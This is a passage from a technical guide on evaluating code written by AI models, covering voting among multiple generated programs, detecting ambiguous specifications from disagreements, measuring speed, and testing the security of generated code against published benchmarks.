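Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program, which accounts for 56% of all the failures. In the reconstruction it fails alone, so any two partners outvote it. Without it, the average would be about 173 failures for a single program and 136 for a group of three, so voting would remove about a fifth of the failures instead of two-thirds. Protection against a rare, very bad program is still useful, especially since this one had a real chance of passing the screen. But more extensive testing would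 also have exposed it, since it failed on about one input in a hundred.

The vote did roughly what Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts against the circumcircle error. On each of the 419 inputs, 18 of the 48 programs fail, so *t* is 0.375 and a vote of three should fail about 32% of the time, or on 133 inputs. Groups of five would average about 111 failures. A vote among all 48 programs would never fail on these inputs, because 30 of the 48 are correct, but it would have failed on all 419 if seven more programs had taken the shortcut.

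Mixing languages and agents did not eliminate shared errors, since many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did many pairs from different agents. However, the eleven Codex programs that passed the screen had no failures. Someone who knew this beforehand would have done better to use one of them than to take a vote among three programs from the whole pool.

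The evidence comes from a single task, with one program per combination of agent, model and language. The task has also been public for decades, so the models may have seen discussions of it, or even solutions, in training.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks, using 224 contest problems of medium difficulty. The researchers had twelve models write five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompts. The prompts asked for the program directly, for step-by-step reasoning, or for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

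If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they should share 6 × 5/30 = 1 failed test by chance. On ordinary inputs, the overlap between the tested programs averaged 2.0 standard deviations above chance, and about two-thirds of the pairs deviated significantly from chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the average rose to 3.4 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that unequal difficulty alone can produce such an overlap, so the overlap does not show that the programs contain the same fault.

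To express what the overlap costs, Nogueira and colleagues compare the actual gain from voting with the gain that independence would give. Suppose that a single program solves 80% of the problems, that independent programs would reach 90% by voting, and that the real vote reaches 84%. The vote has then realised 4 of 10 possible points, or 0.4. In the experiment, votes of three realised 0.43 and votes of five 0.44. Average reliability, meaning the share of cases in which the program or the vote passed every test, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. (The 0.88 is an average over problems. Pooled over all the programs that passed the basic tests, only about 68% passed everything, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

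The effect of mixing depended on what the programs in a vote had in common:

| What the programs may share | Vote of 3, all the same | Vote of 3, mixed | Vote of 5, all the same | Vote of 5, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Most groups in the "mixed" columns differ in several ways at once, so the gains cannot be added together. Still, the choice of model clearly matters most. With three programs, each of the twelve models achieved more of the possible gain when grouped with other models than with copies of itself. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, although one might expect it to produce different errors.

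The gain from voting also depended on which models were paired. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, and their votes of five achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. Votes of five that combined Ministral-3 with the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model did worse than the average single program in the group. The last row of Eckhardt and Lee's arithmetic would lead us to expect this of weak models that are usually wrong on the same inputs.

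No mixture of models was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 by itself, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to correlated failures, but part of the reason is that GPT-4.1 mini was weaker than GPT-OSS.

They also read about 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of looking at totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Exact clustering would split these programs into many small clusters, so a misconception shared by most candidates doesn't necessarily produce a large wrong cluster. That favours the correct programs, if there are any, but it also means that many small clusters aren't evidence of many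 independent attempts.

The models in this experiment were mostly small or already a generation old, and stronger models make fewer of the simple mistakes. Running out of time was the fault in 254 programs. Four models wrote 209 of these, and the strongest models wrote none. Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a favourable case for independence, because each problem has a precise statement and one correct behaviour.

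### What mixing models, languages and prompts buys

Together, the two experiments support starting with the strongest model available, because adding weaker models to the vote can give worse results than using the strongest one alone. If a second model of similar strength is available, they support taking some of the candidates from it. Changing the programming language helps less and makes the programs harder to run side by side, and rewording the prompt hardly helps.

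A test of any mixture of models should compare it with the same number of attempts by one model, since extra attempts bring some improvement anyway. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *More Programs or More Rolls?*, ran this control on mathematics problems. They tested nine different programs, each of which calls a model, against nine identical copies of the simplest program. After 27 runs per problem, each set had produced at least one correct answer on 98.7% of the problems. These programs direct a model's reasoning and do not solve a coding task, so the result is more a warning about how to measure the benefit of diversity than evidence against diversity.

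Mixed programs are more useful for detecting possible errors than for voting on the answer. When *t* is 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs, a vote of three is no better than one program, but all three are wrong together on only 1.25% of inputs, and they disagree on 7.5%. A system that answers only when all three agree would answer 92.5% of the time, and at most 1.4% of its answers would be wrong. In the Launch Interceptor pool, 94% of the groups of three that contain the circumcircle error also contain a program without it. Running such a group on one of the 419 inputs would produce a disagreement, and a person could then look up the geometry.

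Some of the safety systems that Knight and Leveson describe already worked this way. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slat and flap controls, and if their outputs kept differing, the system disconnected so that backup procedures could take over. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed. Neither design needed a majority, which two programs can't provide when they disagree.

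Comparing programs can't reveal an error they all share, and testing can't rule out shared errors at high reliability. If two programs failed independently, each on one input in 10,000, they would both fail on one in 100 million. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming a rate that low takes 300 million inputs without a shared failure, plus an oracle that can recognise one. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

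Evidence from outside the pool can still expose an error that every program shares. The circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three points above, which can be checked with three distance calculations. Any program that returns that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6 is therefore wrong, even if every other candidate gives the same answer.

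## When the specification is missing or ambiguous

The task asks for overlapping intervals to be merged, but it doesn't define "overlapping". Given `[(1, 3), (3, 5)]`, program A merges the two intervals into `[(1, 5)]` and program B keeps them apart. In geometry, these intervals overlap if they include their endpoints, because they share the point 3. In a calendar, a meeting that ends at three does not overlap one that starts at three. Three distance calculations can settle whether points fit inside a circle, but no calculation can settle this disagreement, because only the person who set the task knows which meaning they intended.

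### Ambiguity or error

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a requirement ambiguous when it has two plausible interpretations that lead to different outputs on at least one input. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem ambiguous if some program meets every stated requirement and still isn't what the user wants. Under this definition, a task that accepts any valid order is not ambiguous, because every program that meets its requirements is acceptable. *ClarifyCoder* calls a problem inconsistent if no program can meet all of its requirements. In its example, the task is described as adding 1 to each element of a list, but the sample turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[3, 4, 5]`.

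These definitions suggest a way to classify a disagreement:

1. Shrink the input.
2. For each output, write down the rule that would make it right.
3. Compare each rule with every sentence and example in the task.

When two programs give different outputs on a generated test, the rule behind each output can be checked against the task. If only one rule fits the task, the other output is an error. If both fit, the task is ambiguous. If neither fits, either both programs are wrong or the task contradicts itself.

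On the touching pair, A treats intervals with a common endpoint as overlapping, and B doesn't. Both interpretations fit the task. On the nested pair `[(0, 3), (1, 2)]`, D's output is correct only if a merged interval ends where the last one ends, even when an earlier one reaches further. That rule doesn't fit the task of merging intervals, so D has a bug.

A regular difference between two programs can come from a bug as well as from a different reading of the specification. Of the 43 small lists from the earlier sections, B differs from A on exactly the eight that contain a touching pair, and D differs on exactly the two in which one interval lies strictly inside the other. Irregular behaviour is stronger evidence of a bug, because no sensible reading would explain why B merged some touching pairs and left others apart, if it did so.

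One can also add a clarifying sentence to the task, generate new programs and see whether the disagreement disappears. This check works only if the sentence adds information that the original task lacked. For example, a reminder to handle nested intervals might remove D's bug even though the original task was clear on that point.

### What a vote reports

Four of the five programs merge touching intervals, so that behaviour wins any vote. The result reflects only the models' usual default, which probably comes from well-known versions of this exercise that count touching intervals as overlapping.

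Voting makes things worse for a user who wants a behavior that most of the programs don't implement, just as it does on inputs where most programs are wrong. If a model writes `<=` in 80% of its programs, only the other 20% keep touching intervals separate, and voting over more programs makes that result even less likely to be chosen.

### Choices that every program makes

A choice can also go unnoticed when every program makes it. If the intervals are page ranges, a user may well want pages 1–3 and 4–6 merged into 1–6, since the pages are consecutive. All five programs return `[(1, 3), (4, 6)]`, so comparing them doesn't reveal the ambiguity. Even if a model makes the opposite choice 5% of the time, all five programs make the usual one in 77% of pools.

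In an example from Yang and colleagues, the original task is to compute the product of a number's odd digits, and the ambiguous version is to compute "the product of the digits". For 3526, the intended answer is 15, but multiplying all the digits gives 180. Almost any programmer given the ambiguous version would multiply all the digits, so a pool of programs would probably agree on the wrong answer.

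Sometimes the programs do interpret the specification differently, but their outputs match on the inputs tested. In another of the paper's examples, the specification says "sort the list and return the unique elements in it", and one program returns `sorted(set(l))` while the other returns `list(set(l))`. The paper gives `[4, 3, 1, 2, 5]` as the second program's output on its sample list, but in standard Python both programs return `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, because sets of small whole numbers usually come out in order. The two programs give different outputs on the list `[8, 1]`.

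To expose a silent choice, one can ask a model for a program that deliberately reads the task differently, then search for an input on which it differs from the rest. The model still has to think of the other reading, and a checklist helps with that. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, sort gaps in programming tasks into ten types:

- undefined terms
- the required behaviour
- edge cases
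- index bases and interval boundaries
- the order of operations
- output format
- ties
- units
- what a collection contains
- numerical precision

For the interval task, this list leads to questions about touching endpoints, empty lists, and whether `(3, 3)` counts as an interval. A question is worth asking a person only if the answer would change the output on an input that could occur in practice.

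### How well disagreement signals ambiguity

*ClarifyGPT* (2023) was an early system that used disagreement between programs to decide when to ask the user for clarification. It has a model write several programs for a task, runs them on generated inputs and compares the outputs. If the outputs all match, the system treats the task as clear. If they differ, the model writes questions based on the differences, and the user's answers go into the prompt for the final program.

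This approach treats every disagreement as ambiguity and every agreement as clarity. Yang and colleagues supply data on both assumptions. They took 1,304 Python tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, and had a model write four versions of each: one with an ambiguous word, one with unclear grammar, one with an ambiguous phrase, and one with a detail left out. People checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewrites.

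The models then wrote five programs for each original and each rewritten task. Two programs *conflict* if one passes a test that the other fails. These are the conflict rates on the 164 HumanEval+ tasks. The last column gives the chance that a conflicting pair comes from an ambiguous task, if half of all tasks are ambiguous:

| Source of the programs | Conflicts, clear task | Conflicts, ambiguous task | Chance of ambiguity after a conflict |
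|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% | 67% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% | 56% |
| All five models together | 30.6% | 36.5% | 54% |

A conflict in the mixed pool barely changes the odds that a task is ambiguous, because programs by different models often conflict on clear tasks too. On the BigCodeBench tasks that people had checked, the mixed pool's conflict rates were 51.0% and 57.3%, which brings the chance of ambiguity to only 53%. Mixing models helps detect errors, as it did in the Launch Interceptor pool, but repeated samples from one reliable model give a better signal of ambiguity.

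Agreement between two programs is weak evidence that the specification is clear. Even on the ambiguous HumanEval+ tasks, pairs of programs from the same model agreed 61% to 83% of the time. These figures are somewhat too high, because the measure doesn't count two programs as conflicting when they fail the same tests with different outputs. None of the five models is newer than December 2024, and stronger models would presumably have fewer conflicts caused by bugs.

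Ambiguity lowered pass@1 by 7.2 points on average. GPT-4's score on the BigCodeBench tasks fell by 27 to 32 points for every kind of ambiguity, while no other model's score fell by more than about 10. A drop this uniform may have a cause other than ambiguity, such as the format of GPT-4's replies.

Asking a model whether a task is ambiguous worked poorly. Half of the tasks were ambiguous, and so were about half of the tasks that the models flagged, which is no better than chance. On the checked BigCodeBench tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged every task that contained a phrase with two meanings, but its precision of 50.3% implies that it also flagged about 99% of the clear ones.

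### Leaving the questions to a model

Fang and colleagues tested whether models ask the right questions. Two doctoral students deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 contest tasks and wrote the question and answer that would restore each piece. In each round, the model could either ask one question or return its program. If its question matched one on the list, it received the answer. Otherwise it received a reply that the point was unambiguous, which could mislead a model that had asked about a real gap that the list didn't cover.

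Restoring everything took 1.65 questions per task on average. Most models asked fewer:

| Model | Questions per task | pass@1, complete task | pass@1, task with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 35.0% | 27.2% |

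Gemini generated the most questions but still lost 14 points, because many of them weren't about the gaps in the specification. When a task had two gaps, the best model's questions covered both only 8% of the time. These models are at least a generation old, so current ones may do better.

Some of the lost points may come from errors rather than ambiguity. In one of the paper's sample failures, the task begins with a stack of 100 cards labelled 0, followed by at most 100 operations. The students deleted a sentence stating that the stack always has a card, and the model's program then started with an empty stack. That program is wrong even without the deleted sentence, which follows from the rest of the task.

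In another sample, they deleted an example in which `ABC` becomes `ABCBA`, and the program returned `ABCCBA`. The task as printed still requires a shortest palindrome, so the longer `ABCCBA` is also an error. If specialists who created the gaps on purpose can misclassify such cases, an automatic classifier probably will too.

### BeSpec: predicted and observed behaviour

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeSpec*, built a system that tries to trace each mismatch to its cause. Their example is a game in which a player may erase the element at position *i* if *i* + 1 does not divide it, and the question is whether the player can erase the whole sequence. For `[1, 3]`, the answer is yes if the remaining elements move up after each deletion and no if they keep their old positions. BeSpec works as follows:

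1. A model rewrites the task as numbered clauses, each with one requirement.
2. From the clauses, it predicts properties of correct behaviour and writes each as an executable check. A check can cover the output format, a consequence of the rules, or how the answer should change when the input does.
3. The system generates 20 programs and runs them on inputs without expected outputs.
4. If a program violates a prediction, the system first asks whether the task requires that behaviour. It consults the task's examples, then the majority among programs that pass them, then a model that sees only the original task and the two competing behaviours.
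5. For each confirmed violation, a model decides whether a clause is unclear, missing or wrong, or whether the program has a bug.
6. If a clause is at fault, the model rewrites it, and the system generates new programs. This can happen up to three times.
7. The system returns the program that best fits the examples and the remaining predictions.

For the erasing game, the system adds a clause stating that elements move up after each deletion, and the new programs agree on `[1, 3]`.

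For touching intervals, step 4 falls back on a vote. All five interval programs pass the example, but four merge the touching pair, so the system would presumably make merging a requirement. That is reasonable on a benchmark, where the intended answer is usually the conventional one, but a real user may want touching intervals kept separate.

Over six test settings, BeSpec averaged 44.0% pass@1 with Qwen3-Coder-30B, compared with 35.6% for the best competing method. It averaged 41.3% compared with 34.8% using GLM-4.7-Flash, and 70.6% compared with 64.6% using GPT-5 mini. BeSpec used 60,000 to 122,000 tokens and took 6 to 19 minutes per problem.

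On a sample of 40 problems per model, the researchers compared BeSpec with a majority vote among 20 programs. In relative terms, the vote's pass@1 was about a quarter lower than BeSpec's for the first two models but only 4.7% lower for GPT-5 mini. Repairing the specification may therefore add little for stronger models on contest problems, whose statements are mostly complete.

An audit of the same problems found that the revised specification was better in 55 runs and worse in 12. Only one of the 12 contained a prediction that the audit had found to be false. In the other 11, the model added a false rule or removed a correct one while diagnosing the mismatch or rewriting the clause. Changes to the specification should therefore require a person's approval, even when the predictions behind them look right.

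In 10 of the 120 runs, all the programs reflected the same misreading of the task. In each case, one of the task's examples exposed the mistake. This is a strong reason to supply examples, particularly of cases that a reader could interpret in two ways.

### Asking a person

For the touching pair, a good question fits on a few lines:

> Two meetings run from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. Which result do you want?
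>
> 1. One block from 1 to 5
> 2. Two blocks, 1 to 3 and 3 to 5
> 3. Either is fine
> 4. Neither

When the programs disagree, the question put to the user shows the smallest input on which their outputs differ and is worded in the user's own terms. Like the question given to a model judge, it leaves out how many programs gave each answer and allows "neither" as a reply. It also offers "either is fine", so that a choice the user doesn't care about isn't treated as a requirement.

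An answer covers only one input, so it also needs a general rule, such as "intervals that only touch count as overlapping". The person should confirm the rule, because the answer "1 to 5" doesn't settle whether pages 1–3 and 4–6 should merge. The example then becomes a test and the rule goes into the specification, so nobody has to ask again.

TiCoder, which *ClarifyCodeBench* describes as helping users to formalise what they want, asks them to accept or reject a test. The test might be `merge("[(1, 3), (3, 5)]") == [(1, 5)]`, for example. Accepting a test rules out every program that fails it, and rejecting it rules out every program that passes. In a sample from *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), one generated test matches what the user wants and two do not. Rejecting a test does not reveal the right output, but choosing between two outputs shown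 side by side can.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports a user study of TiCoder with Python developers. The developers evaluate AI-written code using assistants that include the TiCoder workflow, and the study measures whether they complete the tasks correctly, how long they take and how much mental effort the work takes. All three matter when choosing a format for the question.

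The number of questions a person must answer depends on how many differences a machine can settle first. In the interval task, the earlier check that the output covers every interval rejects C and D, which leaves one question.

Judging ambiguity from the text alone is slow. In Yang and colleagues' study, experts spent over 246 hours inspecting and revising 1,312 rewritten requirements, or about 11 minutes on each. They checked more than one thing per requirement, but reviewing a concrete input with two outputs should take far less time.

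### Standards that allow several behaviours

A long and careful specification can still leave behaviour open. *CornerCase* tests programs against RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols. RFCs use "must" for strict rules and "should" for recommendations. Under one RFC, a server should reject a web address containing an encoded null byte (a character with the value zero) if the application does not expect raw data there.

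Most of the web servers tested refused the request with either "400 Bad Request" or "404 Not Found", and both are acceptable. H2O instead redirected the request to an equivalent address, which could trap a client in a loop, and Caddy reported an internal server error. The maintainers fixed both problems. Only two of these four results are faults, so the number of different outputs is a poor measure of the number of bugs.

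*CornerCase* stores the exact RFC sentence behind each test, so anyone examining a disagreement can start from that sentence instead of the whole document. The same practice would help with a short task, where the test with two touching intervals would be stored with the task's phrase about overlapping intervals.

Even with this help, manual review is the bottleneck. Across five protocols, the tests produced 1,059 disagreements. A model scored how likely each was to be a real bug, and applying a cut-off left 218. Grouping those that came from the same rule left 144 for manual inspection. The researchers discarded cases that reflected a design choice, a configurable setting or a rule that permits several behaviours, and combined related cases, which left 42 reports. Maintainers had acknowledged 26 of these as bugs. The cut-off saves a lot of work, but reviewers never see real bugs that score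 below it.

### No specification at all

Sometimes the only instruction is to replace an old function, and nobody wrote down what it should do. Three kinds of evidence can stand in for part of a specification:

| Evidence | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| The existing program | What users get now for a touching pair | Whether anyone intended it |
| The code that calls it | Whether the difference matters there | What future callers will need |
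| Comments, tests, bug reports | What someone wanted when they wrote them | Whether that is still true |

The calling code is often the most useful of these, because it can make a question unnecessary. If that code only adds up the hours that meetings occupy, either program will do, because A and B both give four hours for the touching pair. If it counts blocks, the choice matters, because A gives one and B gives two.

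Copying the existing behaviour is the cautious option when other software depends on it, even if the behaviour began as a mistake. But the old program is a poor guide to cases its users have complained about. If it merges back-to-back meetings and users have asked in a bug report for them to stay separate, matching the old output would reproduce the fault that the replacement may have been meant to fix. Someone then has to ask the users, or whoever is responsible for the calendar.

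## Speed and security properties that outputs do not show

Programs A and E return the same intervals on every valid list, so adding more valid inputs will not put them in different behavioural clusters. But E becomes very slow on long lists, and it evaluates its input text as code. Comparing results misses both faults because it usually ignores running time and side effects such as deleted files. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026), for example, treats two versions of a program as behaving differently only if their outputs or the types of their errors differ.

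### Why short lists hide a slow program

Suppose that A spends one microsecond per interval, mostly on reading the text. E does the same work, but it also compares each interval with every merged block it has built so far, at 0.1 microseconds per comparison. If no intervals overlap, *n* intervals require *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Ignoring the sort, the times are:

| Non-overlapping intervals | A | E |
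|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.006 ms | 0.0075 ms |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 51 ms |
| 10,000 | 10 ms | 5 s |
| 100,000 | 0.1 s | over 8 minutes |

Starting a Python process takes about 20 ms, and that time easily varies by a millisecond between runs. This variation hides a difference of 1.5 microseconds on six intervals. The generator script from the section on inputs never produces more than seven intervals.

Even benchmarks built to measure speed have this weakness. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-examined four such benchmarks, with 1,538 tasks in total. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and one presented as faster. When the researchers ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, only 94 of the supposedly faster ones (6.1%) were measurably faster.

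They then read 308 of the other pairs. In 99 of these, the code had no change that should affect speed, and 15 of those pairs were identical. The remaining 209 had a change that should matter, such as a better algorithm, but the tests did not show it. In one pair, both programs check whether any three numbers in a list sum to zero. The ordinary solution tries every triple, so its time grows with the cube of the list's length, while the faster one's time grows with the square. The longest list in the tests had six numbers, which was too short for this difference to show.

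### Large inputs and hard inputs

Longer lists are necessary, but they may not be enough. If one changes the generator script to draw 10,000 random intervals, the intervals are so long that they almost always merge into a single block (the chance that they don't is about 1 in 10,000). E then compares each interval with only one block, which adds about a millisecond. Its slowness shows only when many blocks stay separate, as they do here:

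```python
def stress(n):
    return repr([(3 * i, 3 * i + 1) for i in range(n)])
```

Sorting provides a better-known example. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, point out that quicksort can take quadratic time on a list in reverse order, but on average takes time proportional to *n* log *n* on a shuffled list of the same length. Their tool WEDGE searches for such hard inputs:

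1. Run the program on existing tests and pick two similar inputs, one of which makes the program execute far more instructions.
2. Show a model how often each line ran on both inputs, and ask for conditions that would explain the difference, such as "the list is in reverse order at this point".
3. Insert those conditions into the program as extra branches.
4. Run a coverage-guided fuzzer for an hour, with a model-written mutator that keeps to the input format.
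5. Remove invalid inputs and keep the ten slowest.

The third step works because the inserted condition gives the fuzzer a new branch to reach. A fuzzer that keeps only inputs that reach new branches would otherwise discard an input that runs old branches a million times.

The researchers tested WEDGE on 33,020 C++ programs for 154 contest problems. Its inputs made programs execute 84.5% more instructions on average than inputs from EvalPerf, a method that mainly increases input size, and 54% more than inputs from generators that a model wrote directly. Compared with the problems' existing tests, the average slowdown was 363-fold but the median was only 1.65-fold, so a minority of programs with a very slow worst case must account for most of the average. When WEDGE ran without the conditions or the special mutator, half of the programs were no slower than on the existing tests.

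An hour of fuzzing per program is a lot for a task like merging intervals. WEDGE also discards inputs on which known correct programs disagree, but someone choosing among candidates has no such programs. A faster method is to have a model write the input generator and improve it with feedback. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of code that models translate between languages, does this by showing the model the best generators so far and profiles of how their inputs ran. To compare candidates, one can give the model each program in turn, ask for a generator of inputs that make it run slowly, and run every program on all the generated inputs. These inputs need no expected outputs because only the running times are compared.

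How well models do this without such help is less clear. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* does not systematically test for performance faults.

### Measuring the difference

Two runs of one program rarely take exactly the same time, because the operating system, the processor's caches and other programs interfere. Two of the four benchmarks that Le and colleagues studied time each program only once. In one pair from these two benchmarks, the "faster" program only reorders some conditions, and 30 runs of each program showed no significant difference in speed.

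The researchers compared the runs with the Mann–Whitney test, which in effect compares every run of one program with every run of the other, giving 30 × 30 = 900 comparisons. If two programs are equally fast, each should win about half of these, and a given program will win 62% or more by chance about 5% of the time. Among 1,538 pairs of equally fast programs, chance alone would therefore produce about 77 apparent improvements, not far below the 94 they found. But in 92 of the 94, the faster program won at least 74% of the comparisons, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of equally fast programs. When comparing many programs, it makes sense to require a large difference as well as a statistically significant one.

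Counting the processor instructions that a program executes gives a steadier measure of speed than timing it, and Yang and colleagues needed only five runs per program. But the count leaves out time spent waiting for memory, a disk or a network, and the two measures can give opposite results. In one experiment, they measured C++ programs that a model had rewritten to run faster. On the ordinary tests, the new versions were 1.32 times as fast as the originals by instruction count but slower by the clock, at 0.93 times the original speed. On WEDGE's inputs, they were 1.62 times as fast by instruction count and 1.18 times as fast by the clock.

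For choosing among candidates, how the time grows is often more informative than any single time. If the time is proportional to *n*ᵏ, doubling *n* multiplies it by 2ᵏ, so *k* is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two times:

```python
from math import log2
from statistics import median
from time import perf_counter

def seconds(program, text, repeats=30):
    times = []
    for _ in range(repeats):
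        start = perf_counter()
        program(text)
        times.append(perf_counter() - start)
    return median(times)

def exponent(program, n):
    return log2(seconds(program, stress(2 * n)) /
                seconds(program, stress(n)))
```

With the times assumed above, `exponent(A, 2000)` is 1 and `exponent(E, 2000)` is about 2. The function starts the clock inside the process because A's exponent would be 0.1 if the times included the 20 ms that Python needs to start. Measuring at five or six sizes and fitting a straight line to the logarithms makes the estimate less sensitive to one bad measurement. The method can't reliably distinguish *n* from *n* log *n*, but that difference rarely affects which program to keep.

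### What a time limit catches

The recorder described earlier stores a timeout as a result, so a difference in speed can appear as a difference in results. With a five-second limit, E times out on about 10,000 or more non-overlapping intervals while A finishes, so the two programs fall into different clusters. The limit does not separate them on shorter inputs or on 10,000 random intervals.

A much tighter time limit would catch E on shorter lists, but it would also fail good programs whenever the machine is busy. A better check is to flag any program that takes more than, say, ten times as long as the fastest candidate on the same large input. If all the candidates are slow, none of them stands out, and if they all time out, the input may look invalid. The exponent would still show the problem, because it compares each program only with itself.

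The right input size depends on what users will send. If no list ever has more than 20 intervals, E wastes at most 19 microseconds per call and its speed does not matter.

### How fast AI-written programs are

Le and colleagues had models write ten demanding tests per task, and repair the ones that failed, to find improvements that the benchmarks' tests had hidden. For one text-processing task, the longest string in the original tests had ten characters, while the new tests included strings of a million. The researchers had confirmed a change that should matter in 209 pairs. Tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 exposed 45% of these differences, tests by GPT-4o 49%, and tests by COFFE, an earlier test generator, at most 2%.

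The new tests also changed the results for programs that models had written. This table gives the share of all 1,538 tasks on which a model's program was significantly faster than the benchmark's ordinary solution:

| Program written by | Original tests | Tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tests by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.2% | 25.7% | 26.1% |
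| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 17.8% | 17.0% |

On about a third of the tasks, then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written a faster program and the original tests did not show it. The low shares in the table are harder to interpret, because a program that failed a test or timed out seems to have counted as "not faster". Some low shares may therefore reflect wrong programs. The table also doesn't show how often a model's program was slower than the ordinary solution.

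### When an attacker picks the input

An honest user may never send more than 20 intervals, but an attacker with access to the program could send 100,000 and keep E busy for eight minutes each time. A slow worst case is therefore also a security flaw.

Newer models can introduce such flaws. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found a case in which earlier models searched for the caller's pattern as literal text, while the newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated it as a regular expression. Given the pattern `(a+)+$` and a run of the letter *a* followed by an exclamation mark, many regular-expression engines try every way of dividing the run into groups. A run of 30 letters can be divided in 2²⁹ ways, or about 537 million, and each further letter doubles the number.

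Comparing outputs can expose this flaw indirectly if some programs in the pool treat the dot in a search for `a.c` as a wildcard and others treat it as a literal dot. Only the programs that treat it as a wildcard will find a match in the text `abc`.

E's other flaw shows on an input like this one:

```python
"__import__('os').remove('notes.txt')"
```

A rejects the text with a `ValueError`. E deletes the file and then crashes, because the deletion doesn't return a list to sort. As with `hello`, the validator would discard this input before the comparison, so the deletion would go unnoticed. Security testing therefore needs a second set of deliberately invalid inputs and a different standard for judging the runs, in which any error is acceptable as long as the program finishes promptly and changes nothing else.

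Random inputs, valid or not, will also miss behaviour that depends on one rare value. If a program misbehaves on a single 64-bit number, the chance that a million random numbers include it is about 5 in 100 trillion. Trying every number would take about 585 years at a billion runs per second. A fuzzer can find the value step by step only if the program checks it in pieces, as in the `DATE` example. Reading the code works better than running it here, because the program has to contain the special value or some trace of it.

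### Scores for function and for security

*CWEval* (2025) points out that a wrong program is easy to identify and discard, but a vulnerability in a working program often goes unnoticed. The benchmark therefore runs tests that check whether each program works and tests that attack it. The tasks require single functions that do something risky, such as writing to a log, but the instructions do not mention security. Santos de Moura and colleagues used the benchmark's 119 tasks to test 32 models, generating 100 programs per task with each model. Among the newest large models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

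The gap is wider on larger tasks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from open-source projects that average 236,000 lines of code. Each feature had once been written with a vulnerability that the project's programmers later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked a coding agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the security risk. The project's existing tests checked whether the new code worked, and tests from the fix checked whether it was secure.

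The SusVibes rows below are for SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read, edit and run code:

| Model and benchmark | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, CWEval | 94% | 66% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SusVibes | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Kimi K2, SusVibes | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SusVibes | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SusVibes | 18.3% | 6.5% | 65% |

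BaxBench tests models on writing complete web back ends. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, its attacks succeeded against around half of the applications that passed the functional tests.

The SusVibes figures don't measure rates for everyday programming, because a human programmer had already got every task wrong, and the models date from 2025. But a program counts as "secure" if it passes tests for known weaknesses, so it may still have others. The models may also have seen a published vulnerability and its repair in training. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) avoids this risk by generating new tasks together with their tests and attacks.

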